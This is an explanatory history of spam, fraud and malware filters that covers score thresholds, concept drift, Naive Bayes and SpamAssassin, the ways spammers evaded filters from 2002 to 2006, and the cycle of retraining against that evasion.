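# Spam, fraud and abuse filters: three decades of retraining against evasion

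## What a filter does, and what it would mean for the work to be finished

A spam filter is a program that examines incoming messages and keeps the unwanted ones out of a user's inbox. Banks run similar programs on card payments, and social platforms run them on posts, comments and new accounts. Most of these programs learn from examples. Engineers collect items that people have labeled abusive or legitimate, and an algorithm finds patterns that distinguish the two. Spammers and fraudsters then look for versions of their material that the program lets through, and the engineers add those versions to the examples and retrain it. This cycle may never produce a filter that nobody needs to retrain. The same doubt applies to AI systems such as chatbots, because their developers fix many failures in the same way, by training on examples of what went wrong.

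### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Such a program is called a classifier. It sorts items into wanted and unwanted using features, which are properties a computer can measure, such as the words in an email, the address of the server that sent it, or the age of the account behind a payment. A labelled example is an item paired with a verdict, either from a person who looked at it or from a later event, such as a cardholder disputing a charge. In training, an algorithm uses labelled examples to set how much each feature counts.

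The verdicts are a little unreliable. In *Email Spam Filtering*, a review of the research, Cormack (2006) reports that people seriously disagree about perhaps up to 3% of messages. A filter that matched one person's labels perfectly would still get some messages wrong by another person's.

Most filters give each item a score, then compare it with a threshold to make a decision. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a teaching page for programmers, gives an example in which one email scores 0.99 and another 0.51, where 1 means certain spam. A threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, while a threshold of 0.95 sends only the first. A legitimate message in the spam folder is a false positive, and a spam message in the inbox is a false negative. Recall is the share of abusive items that the filter catches.

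Some legitimate messages look more like spam than some spam does, so no threshold avoids both errors. Raising the threshold blocks less legitimate mail but lets more spam in. The sensible threshold depends on how much harm each error does. If the score p is an accurate probability that a message is spam, blocking the message has an expected harm of (1 − p) × F, where F is the harm of losing a real message. Delivering it has an expected harm of p × N, where N is the harm of one spam in the inbox. Blocking therefore does less expected harm when p is greater than F / (F + N). If losing a real message is ten times as bad as seeing a spam, the threshold should be 10/11, or about 0.91. If it is a hundred times as bad, the threshold should be about 0.99.

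Nobody knows F exactly, and it varies from message to message. Cormack contrasts an electronic ticket receipt, which the traveller will certainly notice is missing and look for, with a note from a spouse asking the reader to come home right away, which the reader has no reason to expect. An operator can raise recall without improving the classifier by lowering the threshold, but the filter will then misclassify more legitimate mail. Judging progress therefore requires both the rate of missed spam and the rate of misclassified legitimate mail.

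### The same filter on different traffic

What a user sees depends on how much of the incoming mail is spam, as well as on both rates. Suppose a mail service receives 1,000,000 messages, half of them spam, and its filter catches 99% of the spam and blocks 0.1% of the legitimate mail. Then 5,000 spam messages and 499,500 legitimate ones reach inboxes, while 500 legitimate ones are blocked. Spam makes up about 1% of delivered mail. The even split is realistic, since the security company Kaspersky (2026) classed 44.99% of global email traffic in 2025 as spam.

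If spam rises to 90% of the million messages, the filter passes 9,000 of the 900,000 spam messages and delivers 99,900 of the 100,000 legitimate ones, so inboxes are about 8% spam. The filter and its error rates haven't changed, but a user who used to find one spam message for every hundred legitimate ones now finds nine.

The ratio of spam to legitimate mail in the inbox equals the ratio in the traffic, multiplied by the share of spam the filter misses and divided by the share of legitimate mail it delivers. If spam grows from 50% to 90% of traffic, the traffic ratio rises from 1:1 to 9:1, and the inbox ratio also rises ninefold. To bring the inbox back to 1% spam, the filter would have to miss only one spam in 900 instead of one in 100.

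Swings of this size can happen within weeks. Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering*, a paper from Hewlett-Packard's research laboratory, charts one user's mail over a month in which the daily share of spam ranged from 32% to 90%. With the filter in the example, that user's inbox would have been about 0.5% spam on the best day and 8% on the worst.

### The retraining loop

The loop begins when engineers deploy a trained filter on live traffic. Evaders then probe it, which requires no inside knowledge because an ordinary user can send a message and see whether it arrives. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) describes a simulated attack of this kind. The attacker starts from one sample, submits variants at different distances from it, and keeps those the classifier accepts as legitimate. The attacker then blends the accepted variants and adds small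 random changes to produce a large, varied batch that should also get through.

Some recipients report the filter's mistakes. Google says that marking a Gmail message as spam, not spam or phishing trains the system to identify similar messages. A report is weaker evidence than a label, because people press the wrong button and evaders can file false reports or send messages designed to mislead the next round of training, a tactic known as poisoning. Recipients see the spam that reaches their inbox, but Cormack notes that they check the spam folder irregularly or never. Operators therefore receive far more reports of missed spam (false negatives) than of legitimate messages marked as spam (false positives).

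Once the operator has settled on labels, the engineers retrain the classifier with the new examples and redeploy it. Some filters update after every message, while others update in batches, usually because training takes a lot of computation or because people have to check the new material first. The evasion keeps working until the update arrives, and then the evaders start probing the updated filter. This fits Google's own account of Gmail, in which the company credits machine learning "powered by user feedback" with making it easier to adapt to changing spam tactics.

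### Ordinary drift and adversarial drift

Concept drift is any change over time in the data that a filter sees, whether or not evasion causes it. Fawcett describes a craze for playing cards depicting Iraq's most wanted men, which sellers advertised mainly through spam. The messages flooded mailboxes and then stopped, and the words peculiar to them soon became much less useful for identifying spam. The sellers would have sent the same advertisements if filters had not existed. Fawcett also found that the word "christmas" surges in spam late in the year.

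Adversarial drift is concept drift that is a response to the filter. Spammers write "v.ia.g.ra", another of Fawcett's examples, only to defeat a program that looks for the word. Sethi and Kantardzic give three marks of such drift: only the abusive items change, the change depends on which classifier the defender is using, and the change is always meant to make that classifier fail. A rough test is whether the change would have happened without the filter. Real data often mix the two kinds of drift. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, point out that attackers modify malicious software both to add functions and to escape detection, and one new version can do both.

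The distinction between ordinary drift and evasion affects whether the work can be finished. Engineers would have to update a filter now and then even if no one opposed it, because products and seasons change. Continued retraining therefore does not by itself prove that there is an arms race. But evaders, unlike products and seasons, react to each update, so each repair helps determine the next problem.

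Retraining can also fail when an evader has learned enough about legitimate items to imitate them on every feature the classifier uses, an attack that Sethi and Kantardzic discuss. Malicious and legitimate items then overlap, and more labelled examples of the same sort cannot separate them. Somebody has to find a new feature, which is slower and more expensive than labelling.

### Convergence, keeping pace and falling behind

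Cormack's fully autonomous filter would need no configuration, updates, training or feedback. Few people expect to build one, and a more modest standard is enough here. Convergence means that the current filter's error settles at a low level and stays there even as the work spent on it dwindles. If the error stays level only while retraining continues, the filter is keeping pace, and if the error rises despite retraining, the filter is falling behind.

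Telling these apart takes four measurements:

- the error of a frozen filter, which nobody has updated, as it ages
- the error of the filter currently deployed
- the work spent per period, including labelling, computing and the invention of new features
- the harm that gets through, such as spam read or money stolen

| Outcome | Frozen filter's error | Current filter's error | Work per period |
|---|---|---|---|
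| Convergence | levels off | low and steady | falls away |
| Keeping pace | keeps rising | steady | continues or grows |
| Falling behind | keeps rising | rises | continues or grows |

The table has no column for harm because harm can rise or fall under any of the outcomes. As in the inbox example, it depends on how much abuse people send and how much of it the filter misses.

Someone who watches only the current filter can't tell convergence from keeping pace. Yet most published figures give only one of the four measurements, usually the current filter's performance. Kumaran (2019), a Gmail product manager, wrote that Google's machine-learning models, together with its other protections, helped block more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. That recall is impressive, but it comes without a false positive rate, and it could be the same whether the team behind the filter was shrinking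 or doubling every year.

Research on malicious software offers fuller measurements. In *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) trained a detector of malicious Android apps on apps from 2014 and tested it month by month, without retraining, on apps from 2015 to 2018. They scored it by F1, a number between 0 and 1 that combines recall with the share of its alarms that are correct. The detector scored 0.85 in a conventional test, which shuffles old and new apps together. In the month-by-month test, it averaged 0.72 in the first year, 0.51 in the second and 0.39 in each of the last two.

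Monthly retraining on every new app kept the detector's average score at 0.81 over the first two years and 0.79 over all four. This required 201,490 labels, or about 138 a day, but an average company can label only 80 a day, according to an estimate cited by Kan and colleagues. Labelling only the 1% of apps the detector was least certain about took 1,993 labels and raised the four-year average from 0.50 to 0.63. Labelling the least certain 25% took 50,355 labels and raised it to 0.76.

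This looks like keeping pace through continued labelling, but the experiment has limits. The experimenters fixed the labelling schedule in advance, so the result doesn't show whether the work could have tapered off. They also held malicious apps at roughly 10% of the sample, which allows a fair comparison between detectors but doesn't measure harm. The frozen detector was never deployed, and the people who wrote those apps were responding to whatever defences they actually faced, so its decline mixes ordinary drift with evasion of other filters. It might have declined faster if it had been in use. Frozen detectors also age at different rates in different fields. One for Windows programs averaged 0.80 over 21 months, and one for PDF files averaged 0.97 over ten weeks.

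Some retraining may be avoidable. Berruz Chungata and colleagues trained classifiers to tell families of Android malware apart and compared three policies. A small neural network averaged 82% accuracy when they never retrained it and 97% when they retrained it on every batch of 50 samples. Under the third policy, a clustering algorithm grouped similar samples, and the researchers retrained only when the quality of the grouping changed sharply from one stretch of data to the next. This gave 95% accuracy with over 58% fewer retrainings. The accuracies are upper bounds because the researchers tuned the models on the test data, having too few samples to do otherwise. The saving is also most reliable when drift is not designed to evade detection. Sethi and Kantardzic warn that an evader can design changes that slip past both the filter and the drift detector, so that nothing triggers retraining.

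## 1994 to 2002: blocklists, hand-written rules and the first learned filters

In May 1978, before bulk email was called spam, a marketer at Digital Equipment Corporation advertised a new computer to about 400 users of the ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet. A representative of the network made him promise not to do it again, and nobody else tried for a long time. Advertisers returned once the internet opened to commerce. In April 1994 two lawyers from Phoenix, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, hired a programmer to post an advertisement about the US green card lottery to as many Usenet discussion groups as possible. Email soon became the main channel because messages cost almost nothing to send and huge address lists were easy to get. By 1998 roughly a tenth of all email was spam.

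Administrators began by blocking senders. Around 1996 the network engineers Paul Vixie and Dave Rand started a list of internet addresses that had sent spam. They distributed it through the domain name system, the internet's directory, so a mail server could look up each machine that connected to it and refuse mail from the listed ones. A blocklist takes few resources to run and needs no labelled messages, but it can block legitimate mail, because one machine may send both spam and legitimate mail, and an innocent sender can inherit a listed address. A spammer can also evade the list by moving to a new address. Blocklist operators also came into conflict with each other. In August 1999 Vixie and Rand's organisation listed the mail servers of ORBS, another blocklist, because it considered ORBS's testing of other people's servers abusive.

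Other people wrote rules about the messages themselves. Graham (2002), a programmer who had spent about six months writing such rules, reports in *A Plan for Spam* that searching for the single word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam and flagged 1.2% of his legitimate mail. The last few percent of spam were much harder to catch, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate messages. Rules also became outdated. Justin Mason, who used and extended a 1997 rule-based script called filter.plx for several years, later told readers not to run the old code because spam no longer looked anything like it had.

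### From Bayes' rule to a spam filter

In 1998 Sahami, Dumais and two colleagues proposed, in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, learning a filter from a user's own mail instead of writing rules by hand. Sahami was at Stanford and the others were at Microsoft Research. The four objected that hand-written rules needed constant tuning, and that most gave only a yes or no instead of a probability that could be compared with a threshold.

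Their method, Naive Bayes, starts from Bayes' rule, which turns the frequency of words in spam into the probability that a message containing those words is spam:

P(spam | words) = P(words | spam) × P(spam) / P(words)

The same rule holds for legitimate mail. Dividing one equation by the other removes P(words) and leaves the odds that the message is spam:

P(spam | words) / P(legit | words) = [P(spam) / P(legit)] × [P(words | spam) / P(words | legit)]

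The first bracket is the ratio of spam to legitimate mail in the traffic. The second is hard to estimate by counting, because most whole combinations of words have never appeared before. Naive Bayes avoids this problem by assuming that, within spam, the presence of one word does not change the chance of finding another, and likewise within legitimate mail. P(words | spam) then equals P(first word | spam) × P(second word | spam) and so on. A program can estimate each of these factors by counting.

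Suppose a user has saved 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones, and a new message reads "Click for your free prize before the meeting". These invented counts cover the four words that matter:

| Word | Spam messages with it | Legitimate messages with it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| free | 400 | 40 | 10 |
| prize | 150 | 5 | 30 |
| click | 300 | 20 | 15 |
| meeting | 10 | 200 | 1/20 |

If half of incoming mail is spam, the odds start at 1 to 1. Multiplying by the four ratios (10 × 30 × 15 × 1/20) raises them to 225 to 1, a spam probability of 225/226, or 0.996. "Meeting" cut the odds by a factor of 20, but the other three words raised them by a factor of 4,500. If only a tenth of the mail were spam, as in 1998, the odds would start at 1 to 9 and end at 25 to 1, a probability of 0.96.

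Multiplying the ratios relies on the independence assumption, which is false for real mail. Suppose 120 of the 150 spam messages with "prize" also contain "free", and so do 4 of the 5 legitimate ones. The pair then has a ratio of 30, whereas multiplying 10 by 30 gave 300. The ratio for "prize" alone is also 30, so "free" adds no evidence. Using 30 instead of 300 lowers the odds from 225 to 22.5 and the probability of spam from 0.996 to 0.957. Naive Bayes often classifies mail correctly but is overconfident, because it counts related words as separate evidence.

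### The 1998 experiments

Sahami and colleagues knew that this made their probabilities unreliable. They still set the threshold at 99.9% because it seemed reasonable when they looked at the scores. If the probabilities were accurate, that threshold would treat losing a legitimate message as 999 times as bad as delivering a spam. Overconfident probabilities make the filter less cautious than that ratio suggests.

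Their main data set held 1,789 messages, of which 1,578 were junk. The researchers trained the filter on the oldest 1,538 and tested it on the 251 that arrived later. They dropped words that appeared fewer than three times, then kept the 500 features that best separated the two classes. Using words alone, the filter caught 94.3% of the junk and blocked 6.6% of the legitimate mail. Adding about 35 hand-picked phrases, such as "FREE!", barely helped. Adding about 20 other features, most of which came out of one short meeting, raised the share of junk caught to 98.3%, and the filter blocked no legitimate mail. These features recorded, for example, whether the sender's address ended in .edu, whether the message had an attachment and what time it arrived, since most junk came at night.

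When the researchers split junk mail into pornographic and other junk, recall on a similar data set dropped from 94.2% to 77.0%. They attributed the drop mainly to having fewer examples from which to estimate each category.

The most realistic test used one user's mail. The researchers trained a filter on 2,593 messages from the previous year and ran it on all the mail the user received in the following week. It caught 36 of 45 junk messages and blocked 3 of 177 legitimate ones. Recall was 80%, compared with 98.3% in the earlier test, which had used saved folders from which users had already deleted many legitimate messages after reading them. One of the three blocked messages was a spam that somebody had forwarded with a comment, and the other two were unimportant news stories, so Sahami and colleagues judged the filter fit for commercial use. The sample is too small to give a reliable estimate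 of how often the filter would block important mail. A filter that lost one important message in every hundred legitimate ones would have about a one in six chance of losing none in 177.

Microsoft built its first commercial filter on the same principle. Twenty people collected and labelled their own mail by hand, and the company trained the filter on that mail, then left it unchanged for many months. The filter kept working, and words like "free" and "money" remained good signs of spam for a long time, because spam itself hardly changed. Few mailboxes had filters yet, so spammers had little to gain from changing their wording. The filter's steadily low error was therefore not evidence of convergence, since it had not yet faced much evasion.

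### SpamAssassin's points system

Mason rewrote filter.plx from scratch and released the result in April 2001 as SpamAssassin, a free program that became the best-known rule-based filter. Each rule carries a score, according to the SpamAssassin help page *Adjusting Rule Scores*. The program adds up the scores of all the rules that match a message and marks it as spam if the total reaches a threshold. An early SpamAssassin manual called the default threshold of 5.0 "quite aggressive", advised internet providers to use 8.0 or 10.0, and recommended deleting mail automatically only at 15.0 or above. The default was still 5 in version 4.0.2, from 2025.

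A score file from a later release of SpamAssassin shows how rule scores add up. In the program's simplest configuration, a "Dear Friend" greeting adds 2.683 points and a money-back offer adds 2.910. Neither is enough alone, but a message with both scores 5.593 and goes to the spam folder. Another rule subtracts 1.000 if the message has passed only through mail servers that the user's system trusts. The same message would then score 4.593 and reach the inbox.

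Software chose most of the scores for SpamAssassin's hand-written rules. The developers first used a genetic algorithm, which tries many sets of scores and recombines the best, and switched to a perceptron, a very simple neural network, in version 3.0.0. They tuned the scores in the later file to block about one legitimate message in 2,500 at the default threshold. The rules still needed upkeep, and in August 2002 the developers were already removing ones that no longer matched any mail.

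Naive Bayes, like SpamAssassin, can score a message by adding points. Taking logarithms turns its product into a sum, so the words in the example contribute 1.00, 1.48, 1.18 and −1.30 points, for a total of 2.35. Naive Bayes derives each word's weight separately, which is why related words count twice. SpamAssassin's algorithm sets all the scores jointly and can give less to rules that tend to match the same messages, but somebody has to think of every rule.

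### Graham's plan

Graham's essay of August 2002 made learned filters popular. In an interview with the computing association USENIX, he said he had not invented Bayesian spam filtering, only a version that worked well and was easy to implement. He trained it on about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones, all from his own mail. Graham counted nearly every word and code fragment in each message, including the headers that record its route, whereas Sahami and colleagues had kept 500 features. The filter found signs he would not have looked for, such as "ff0000", the web code for bright red, which was as strong an indicator of spam as any pornographic term.

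For each new message, the filter picks the fifteen words whose spam probabilities are furthest from 0.5 and combines them with the Naive Bayes formula, starting from even odds. Graham adjusted the details by trial and error. He doubled the counts from legitimate mail to protect it, kept every word's probability between 0.01 and 0.99, and assigned 0.4 to words new to the filter. In the worked example, the doubling halves each ratio, so the odds fall from 225 to about 14 and the probability falls to 0.93, still above Graham's threshold of 0.9. He found that the exact threshold hardly mattered because few messages scored near the middle, as one would expect from a method that pushes probabilities too close to 0 or 1.

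Graham reported missing fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000, with no false positives. He did not describe how he had tested the filter, and the figures came from his own mailbox, which was unusual. The word "Lisp", the name of a programming language, appeared in much of his legitimate mail and none of his spam, so it was strong evidence that a message was legitimate. But one spam message got through because it happened to mention several programming languages and a friend's surname, and spammers would later add innocent words to their messages on purpose.

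The programmer David Mertz ran a more independent test that same month. Mertz (2002), in *Spam Filtering Techniques*, compared four filters on his own mail, including another programmer's version of Graham's method:

| Filter | Spam missed, of 1,916 | Legitimate mail blocked, of 1,851 |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes on words | 97 | 4 |
| Naive Bayes on three-character sequences | 142 | 2 |
| SpamAssassin's rules | 358 | 5 |
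| Pyzor, a shared list of known spam | 971 | 0 |

The word filter missed 5% of spam, about ten times the rate Graham reported, but SpamAssassin's rules missed 19%. The comparison is a little unfair to SpamAssassin, because Mertz had switched off its optional blocklist checks and his spam included many probable virus attachments, which SpamAssassin was not designed to catch. His training and test messages also partly overlapped, which favours filters that learn. Even so, a short program that counted words did at least as well as rules written over several years, and probably better.

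### Predictions of victory

Graham did not expect any fixed filter to last. He wrote that "spam evolves", and compared earlier methods to pesticides that breed resistant insects. He proposed that every mail program have two delete buttons, one for ordinary mail and one for spam. Each press would add a labelled example for retraining the filter, with almost no effort from the user. If spammers misspelled a word to avoid a rule, the misspelling would soon become stronger evidence of spam than the word itself. Since each user's filter would be different, a spammer could not tune a message against one filter and expect it to pass the rest.

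Graham expected the loop to end for economic reasons. Spammers could disguise everything except the sales pitch, so filters would force them to weaken it or lose most of their audience. If filtering became good enough, he wrote, spam "will stop working, and the spammers will actually stop sending it." He estimated that sending a million messages cost about $200 and drew 15 responses at best, or roughly $13 per response. If filters stopped 95% of the messages and the remaining recipients responded at the same rate, each response would cost about $267, a twentyfold increase that few spammers' profit margins could absorb.

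The argument depends on nearly everyone having a good filter. If half of recipients had perfect filters and the other half had none, the cost per response would only double, to about $27. Graham (2002) recognized this condition in *Will Filters Kill Spam?*, arguing that spammers would give up if everyone's mail were filtered as well as his. By December 2002 he was receiving about 45 spam messages a day and seeing about one a week. The argument also assumes that sending does not become much cheaper.

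Some network operators doubted that filters reduced spam at all. In August 2002 Barry Shein, who ran an internet provider, wrote on the mailing list of the operators' group NANOG (2002) that nobody had really measured whether they did. He argued that a filter might block a million messages a day while spammers sent more that got past it. He pointed out that shutting down email for an hour a day would also block some spam, and he wanted evidence that filters did better than that. He favoured charging for bulk commercial email.

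In January 2004 Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, told the World Economic Forum in Davos, "Two years from now, spam will be solved," according to CBS News' *Gates*. He was relying on methods other than filters, although people often remember the prediction as being about them. Senders might have to solve a puzzle, or their computers might have to do a calculation that took little time for one message but a great deal for a million. His favourite method was a payment that the sender would lose if the recipient rejected the message. The Irish Examiner's *Gates vows to have spam swallowed in two years* reported him as saying that filters would not be the "magic solution" because spammers were already using random words and replacing text with pictures. A Microsoft spokesman, quoted in Datamation's *Gates Predicts Death of Spam*, said more modestly that spam would be "almost an afterthought".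 Virus Bulletin's *Most-spammed sees end in sight* (2004) noted that by November Gates was again giving himself two years.

The deadline passed in January 2006 with spam still making up most email. CRN's *Bill Gates' Spam Prediction Misses Target* cited figures from the security company MX Logic that put it at 68% of traffic in 2005, down from 77% the year before. Payment schemes had made no progress. According to the security writer Graham Cluley's *Microsoft admits Bill Gates was wrong*, Microsoft itself reported some years later that spam made up 97% of all email. Paul Graham's prediction that spammers would stop sending also failed, since Kaspersky still classed almost 45% of email as spam in 2025.

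But Graham was right about the inbox, and Gates had underrated filtering, the method most responsible for reducing spam there. One analyst told CRN in 2006 that spam had been solved because filtering had made it manageable, though it would never disappear. Scott Chasin, MX Logic's technology chief, disagreed. He said users still saw plenty of spam, and the industry was still paying to deliver it, defend against it and respond to spammers' changing tactics.

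## 2002 to 2006: spammers adapt and retraining becomes continuous

The changing tactics that Chasin described were largely a response to filters. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman (2007) write that as filters spread, spammers quickly learned which words to avoid and which to add. Their article in Communications of the ACM, *Spam and the Ongoing Battle for the Inbox*, draws on Microsoft's experience with its webmail service, Hotmail.

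### Disguised words

In the earlier example, "free", "prize" and "click" raised the odds of spam to 225 to 1, even though the message also contained "meeting". If the spammer writes "fr.ee", "pr|ize" and "cl-ick", a human reader still understands the offer, but the filter finds only fragments it has never seen, which carry little or no weight. "Meeting" then determines the result, and the odds become 20 to 1 that the message is legitimate.

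Retraining can teach a filter to recognize any one disguised spelling. As Graham had predicted, a misspelling that appears only in spam soon becomes stronger evidence of spam than the word itself. But a six-letter word has five gaps between its letters, and a spammer who can put any of ten punctuation marks in each gap, or leave it empty, has 161,050 disguised versions to choose from. Most will not appear in the training data before they appear in an inbox.

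Fawcett reports that some filters therefore removed punctuation from inside words before looking them up, which turned every version back into the same word. They also counted the punctuation as further evidence of spam. But a programmer had to think of removing it, because a filter that only counted words could not have learned to do so from any number of labelled messages. Fawcett expected much of the work on spam filters to shift from learning algorithms to features, particularly to methods that could generate new features automatically as spammers found new distortions.

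### HTML tricks

Many senders write email in HTML, the code behind web pages, so a filter can read something different from what the recipient sees. Spammers split words with HTML comments, which mail programs do not display, and replaced letters with numeric codes that mail programs turn back into letters. Graham-Cumming's talk *Novelty, Trends and Questions* (2004) describes a more elaborate trick, in which spammers arrange fragments of text in the columns of an invisible table. The recipient reads across the rows and sees a normal message, but a filter that reads the code in order gets one column of fragments after another.

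The obvious answer is to process the HTML as the recipient's mail program would. POPFile, a free learned filter, did this, according to slides by Graham-Cumming (2003), who worked on it. One spam in the slides hid a news report about air strikes in Iraq inside invalid code, so that the filter would process the report without the recipient seeing it. POPFile learned to classify mail from examples, but programmers had to tell it which code to ignore. The same was true of CRM114, another learned filter, in which stripping out spurious comments was one of only two steps that were not entirely learned, according to a mailing-list post by wsy (2003), *Suggestion for HTML analysis*.

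Goodman and colleagues explain that a large mail service could not easily copy this approach, because full HTML processing took too much computing power on a server. Imitating the mail program accurately also meant reproducing its quirks. For example, Internet Explorer accepted malformed color codes, which spammers used to disguise the color of hidden text.

In 2003, 5% of spam sent to Hotmail wrote ordinary letters as numeric codes. Microsoft and others began to detect the trick, and by 2004 its share had fallen to 0%. Over the same period, the share of Hotmail spam that broke up words with comments or other HTML tags rose from 7% to 15%.

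Numeric codes were easier to filter than broken-up words because they come in few varieties and hardly ever appear in legitimate mail. A single feature, "an ordinary letter written as a code", covers the trick whatever the word, and it can carry a heavy weight without blocking much real mail. Spammers can break up a word in many ways, some of them hard to detect. A filter that looks for comments will miss made-up tags, and one that looks for both will miss a zero-width image in the middle of a word. Legitimate mail may also contain tags inside words, for example when a newsletter enlarges or colors the first letter of a heading.

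Graham-Cumming examined 28 million spam messages that the security company Sophos had collected between July 2003 and April 2004, and found that spammers were using HTML comments less. This could be consistent with the Hotmail figures, because the Hotmail category also included other tags, and spammers may have moved from comments to those. About 80% of the messages used some trick, but the share with none was growing. Graham-Cumming thought this was because some spammers had realized that tricks made their mail easier to spot.

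Other spammers used more tricks in each message. The average Hotmail spam used 1.33 tricks in 2003 and 1.73 about a year later, according to a SpamAssassin developer's conference notes on the Apache wiki (2004). The share of spam with links to reputable websites, which spammers added to confuse filters that checked links, rose from zero to 10%. A filter can't simply treat such links as suspicious, because legitimate mail contains many of them.

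### Padding with innocent words

Adding links to good sites is a form of padding, in which the spammer adds words that count in a message's favor rather than hiding the words that count against it. Two more words as innocent as "meeting" would cut the odds in the worked example from 225 to 1 to about 0.56 to 1, and the filter would deliver the message. Spammers often wrote the extra words in white on a white background so recipients would not notice them.

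Graham had argued in December 2002 that padding would fail because the most innocent words, such as friends' names and terms from one's work, differ from person to person. This argument works well for a filter trained on one person's mail, but a large provider may use one filter for millions of people, and a spammer can open an account there and test messages against it.

In 2005 Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how much padding such a shared filter could withstand. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users, and tested them on mail from the first days of May 2004. One used Naive Bayes. The other used maximum entropy, a form of logistic regression that sets the weights of all the words jointly, and it missed 31% less spam. Lowd and Meek then estimated how many added words would get half of the currently blocked spam through:

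| How the spammer chooses words | Words needed against Naive Bayes | Words needed against maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | backfires | backfires |
| Common in ordinary English (best list) | 898 | 845 |
| Much commoner in ordinary English than in spam (best list) | 112 | 149 |
| By testing words on the filter | 59 | 20 |
| By testing for the most effective words | 29 | 9 |

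Random words made a message look more like spam, because so many spammers were already using them. Choosing words by sending test messages to the filter worked far better. The most effective lists took over 60,000 test messages to find, but Lowd and Meek thought even 100,000 was reasonable for a spammer trying to get 10 million messages past a filter. The more accurate filter was also easier to fool this way, because it had put such large weights on some innocent words that nine of them were enough.

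The only effective remedy that Lowd and Meek found was frequent retraining. In a preliminary experiment, padding spam with the most effective words made the Naive Bayes filter block 87% less spam and the maximum entropy filter over 99.9% less. They then retrained both filters on 5,000 recent messages in which the spam was padded, giving these messages extra weight. After retraining, both filters blocked at least 99.8% as much spam as before the attack, and in most tests slightly more.

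This impressive recovery came in a test that drew its padding from the same list of 1,000 words as the new training data. The result shows that retraining can make a known list useless, but not what happens when the spammer looks for another. Lowd and Meek assume, "and hope!", that filters can retrain faster than spammers can find new lists.

### Pictures of text

A spammer can evade a text filter by putting the sales pitch in a picture, leaving only the harmless text beside it for the filter to analyze. *The rise and rise of image-based spam* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) traces how these pictures changed as filters got better at detecting them.

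In 2003 spammers usually stored the pictures on a website, and mail programs fetched them when recipients opened the messages. This kept the messages small and, according to SC Media's *The future of image spam*, could also let spammers see which addresses were active. Mail programs began to block remote images by default, so spammers attached the pictures instead.

At first, the attached pictures were identical across millions of messages. A filter could reduce each one to a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and compare it with the hashes of known spam. But changing a single pixel completely changes an ordinary hash, so spammers began adding random specks to every copy. Others cut the picture into random rectangles that the mail program put back together.

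Some filters added optical character recognition, which converts a picture of text back into text that a word-based filter can score. Spammers drew random lines through the letters to defeat it. They also tried fonts so distorted that people could barely read them, but soon gave those up, presumably because the messages weren't producing sales. In August 2006 they began sending animated pictures, with frames of random noise shown for a fraction of a second before and after the real message. A filter could find the message by picking the frame that stayed on screen longest. Spammers then split the pixels of the message between two transparent frames, neither of which was readable alone. The developers of a character-recognition add-on for SpamAssassin reported that their latest version could merge the frames and read the result.

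Goodman and colleagues doubted that character recognition was practical on a mail server because they considered it too slow and probably not accurate enough on deliberately distorted text. Filter makers also used signs that took less computation to check, such as the range of colors in a picture, how well it compressed and whether it was animated. Graham-Cumming saw a danger for spammers in this, since a filter could detect the disguise without reading the message, as filters had already done with disguised words.

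Image spam still grew very fast. The security company IronPort put it at 1% of spam in June 2005 and 16% a year later, although Out-Law's *Spam volumes rocket as images bypass filters says security firm* quotes the company as saying 12%. IronPort also claimed that 78% of image spam got past older kinds of filter, but that figure deserves some caution because the company sold newer ones. According to IBM, image spam made up over 40% of all spam by the end of 2006.

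Image spam fell just as quickly. *The end of image spam* (Salek, 2007) cites figures from another security company, Marshal, showing a drop from a peak of 40% of all spam earlier that year to 15.6% in the week ending 20 May 2007. Marshal's product director thought better filters might be the reason. The total amount of spam had not fallen, so spammers had apparently switched to other methods. IBM recorded a new wave of image spam in December 2013, so a filter that had lost what it learned from the old examples would have needed retraining.

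### A hundred thousand volunteers

Filters had to keep up with ordinary drift as well as evasion. In one archive that Fawcett examined, the words "nigeria", "lagos" and "beneficiary" surged in the same week of 2002, as messages asking for help moving money out of Nigeria became common. Before then, "nigeria" had not been a strong sign of spam.

Microsoft's first spam filter had relied on 20 people who labelled their mail once. To collect fresh labels, the company built a system called the Feedback Loop. Hulten, Goodman and Rounthwaite, in *Filtering Spam E-mail on a Global Scale*, report that it enrolled over 100,000 randomly selected Hotmail users who agreed to help. Every day Microsoft picked one message at random from each volunteer's mail and asked the volunteer whether it was spam. Not everyone answered every day, but the company received tens of thousands of labels daily, and over two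 million from April to June 2003.

The random choice matters as much as the numbers because users who choose what to report tend to report the spam that offends them most, which leaves dull spam underrepresented. They also have little reason to report legitimate mail that arrived safely. A random sample includes dull spam and legitimate mail in roughly the proportions in which they arrive.

Gmail relied on its "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" buttons instead. Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen report in *The War Against Spam* that this caused difficulty at Google because many users rarely or never press the buttons. If 1,000 people receive a new kind of spam, 400 report it, and the training process treats the unreported messages as legitimate, it will learn from 600 wrong labels and 400 right ones. Google used rules of thumb to choose which unreported messages to trust, along with learning methods that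 can use unlabelled mail. The buttons do provide labels quickly, because every user who sees a new campaign can report it at once. This speed is valuable against phishing, which tricks people into giving away passwords, because the senders may change a campaign's source and content every hour.

The Feedback Loop's labels still contained mistakes, and some volunteers may have mislabelled mail on purpose. Lowd and Meek did not report raw error rates because they found the labels too noisy.

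### Better algorithms and a week's head start

More labels were useful only if Microsoft could train on them quickly. By 2007 it could train a new filter from scratch on more than a million messages in about an hour, according to Goodman and colleagues. Training repeatedly adjusted tens or hundreds of thousands of weights until the filter's scores fitted the labels as closely as possible.

Logistic regression and support vector machines, which both set the weights jointly, could halve the amount of spam that got through compared with Naive Bayes. Training one filter to find the difficult messages and a second on those alone could cut missed spam by another 20% or more. Some researchers built two compression programs, one suited to spam and the other to legitimate mail, and checked which shrank a new message more. This method worked on characters instead of words, so splitting a word did little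 to affect the result. But the models were large and could contain pieces of people's real mail, which made them awkward for a company to distribute.

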